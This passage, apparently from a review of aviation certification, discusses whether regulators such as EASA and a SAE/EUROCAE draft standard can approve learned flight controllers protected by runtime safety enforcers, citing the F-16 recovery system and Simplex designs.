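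These limits rule out much of the work on learned controllers. The first edition excludes networks trained by reinforcement learning, even if their weights are fixed after training, and networks that keep retraining in service, as in Neural Simplex. The training method of the controller on Jäger and colleagues' robot would probably qualify, because the controller learned by imitating examples. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second edition, and EUROCAE expects a report in June 2027 on what the standard lacks in that area.

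### Whether an enforcer lowers the burden on the learned part

F3269 exists largely to allow this for unmanned aircraft. The guidance on machine learning is more cautious and calls for evidence about the learned component itself. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists requirements, robustness tests, data quality controls, and monitoring in service. The draft standard likewise focuses on the development process and measured performance. Neither source calls for a closed-loop proof. This evidence is about the learned controller, as in the second of the four views, but it consists mainly of records and tests.

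EASA says that the effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system, and that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The passage concerns tools that approved organisations use, such as maintenance-support software, not controllers in flight. The same reasoning would justify less effort for a controller behind a sound enforcer, since the aircraft's safety no longer relies on the controller's output. But an enforcer checks only whether a command leaves the aircraft recoverable. The flight may still rely on the controller to reach a runway before the fuel runs out, unless the fallback can also land the aircraft.

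The SAE and EUROCAE presentation mentions no reduction in level for a learned component behind an enforcer, but there may be an indirect route. The cap at level C applies to the item that contains the model, and the draft leaves the existing standards for whole systems in place. If those standards let engineers assign the model a lower level because an independent fallback covers its failures, a function otherwise too critical for the draft could come within its scope. The engineers would then have to show that the fallback is independent of the model.

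Grosvenor and colleagues go much further and claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" a pattern in which learned models generate proposals, fixed rules check them and validated physics determines the outcome. They work for the company that builds a system on this pattern. They acknowledge that their sources, which include concept papers, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard, don't form a single certification regime. Aviation guidance may be moving toward this pattern, but the documents from EASA and the standards committee don't yet require an enforcer.

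### Can a certifier approve a checker that works in flight?

A certifier can study a roll-and-pull manoeuvre, fly it and look for conditions in which it fails. A checker of the second school computes a new result in every control period. The objection to approving such a checker is that it means approving results nobody can review beforehand.

Supporters reply that engineers can verify the checker once. The program stays the same when its inputs change, so a proof that it accepts only safe plans covers every plan it receives. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that enforcers in general are usually easier to verify than high-performance controllers because they can ignore everything except safety.

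The F-16 case supports this reply. Nobody inspected the student pilot's recovery path in advance, because the software predicted it during the dive. Engineers could instead examine the prediction method, the terrain data and the manoeuvre. A program that searches for new manoeuvres, or computes sets of reachable states for many aircraft, is far more complicated, so the F-16 is a better precedent for online prediction than for online search.

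Black-Box Simplex narrows the gap by separating the search for a plan from checking it, so a certifier needs to examine only the checker and its assumptions.

An enforcer that changes itself is harder to approve. In Maderbacher and colleagues' adaptive Simplex design, the proved region grows during use, so two aircraft delivered with identical software would soon switch controllers at different points. The theorem establishes that each extension is safe, but an investigator would need a record of the extensions to reconstruct why one of the aircraft allowed a command. EASA includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in service, in the evidence it expects for AI systems. A manufacturer could meet a similar demand here by growing the region in a simulator and freezing it before delivery, but the enforcer would then intervene more often in situations the simulation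 had not covered.

Fixed fallbacks also have practical advantages, whatever is proved about a checker. They need little computing power, which matters on older aircraft, where designers may settle for a climb, a descent or a turn at a set rate. Pilots accepted the F-16's manoeuvre partly because it matched their training.
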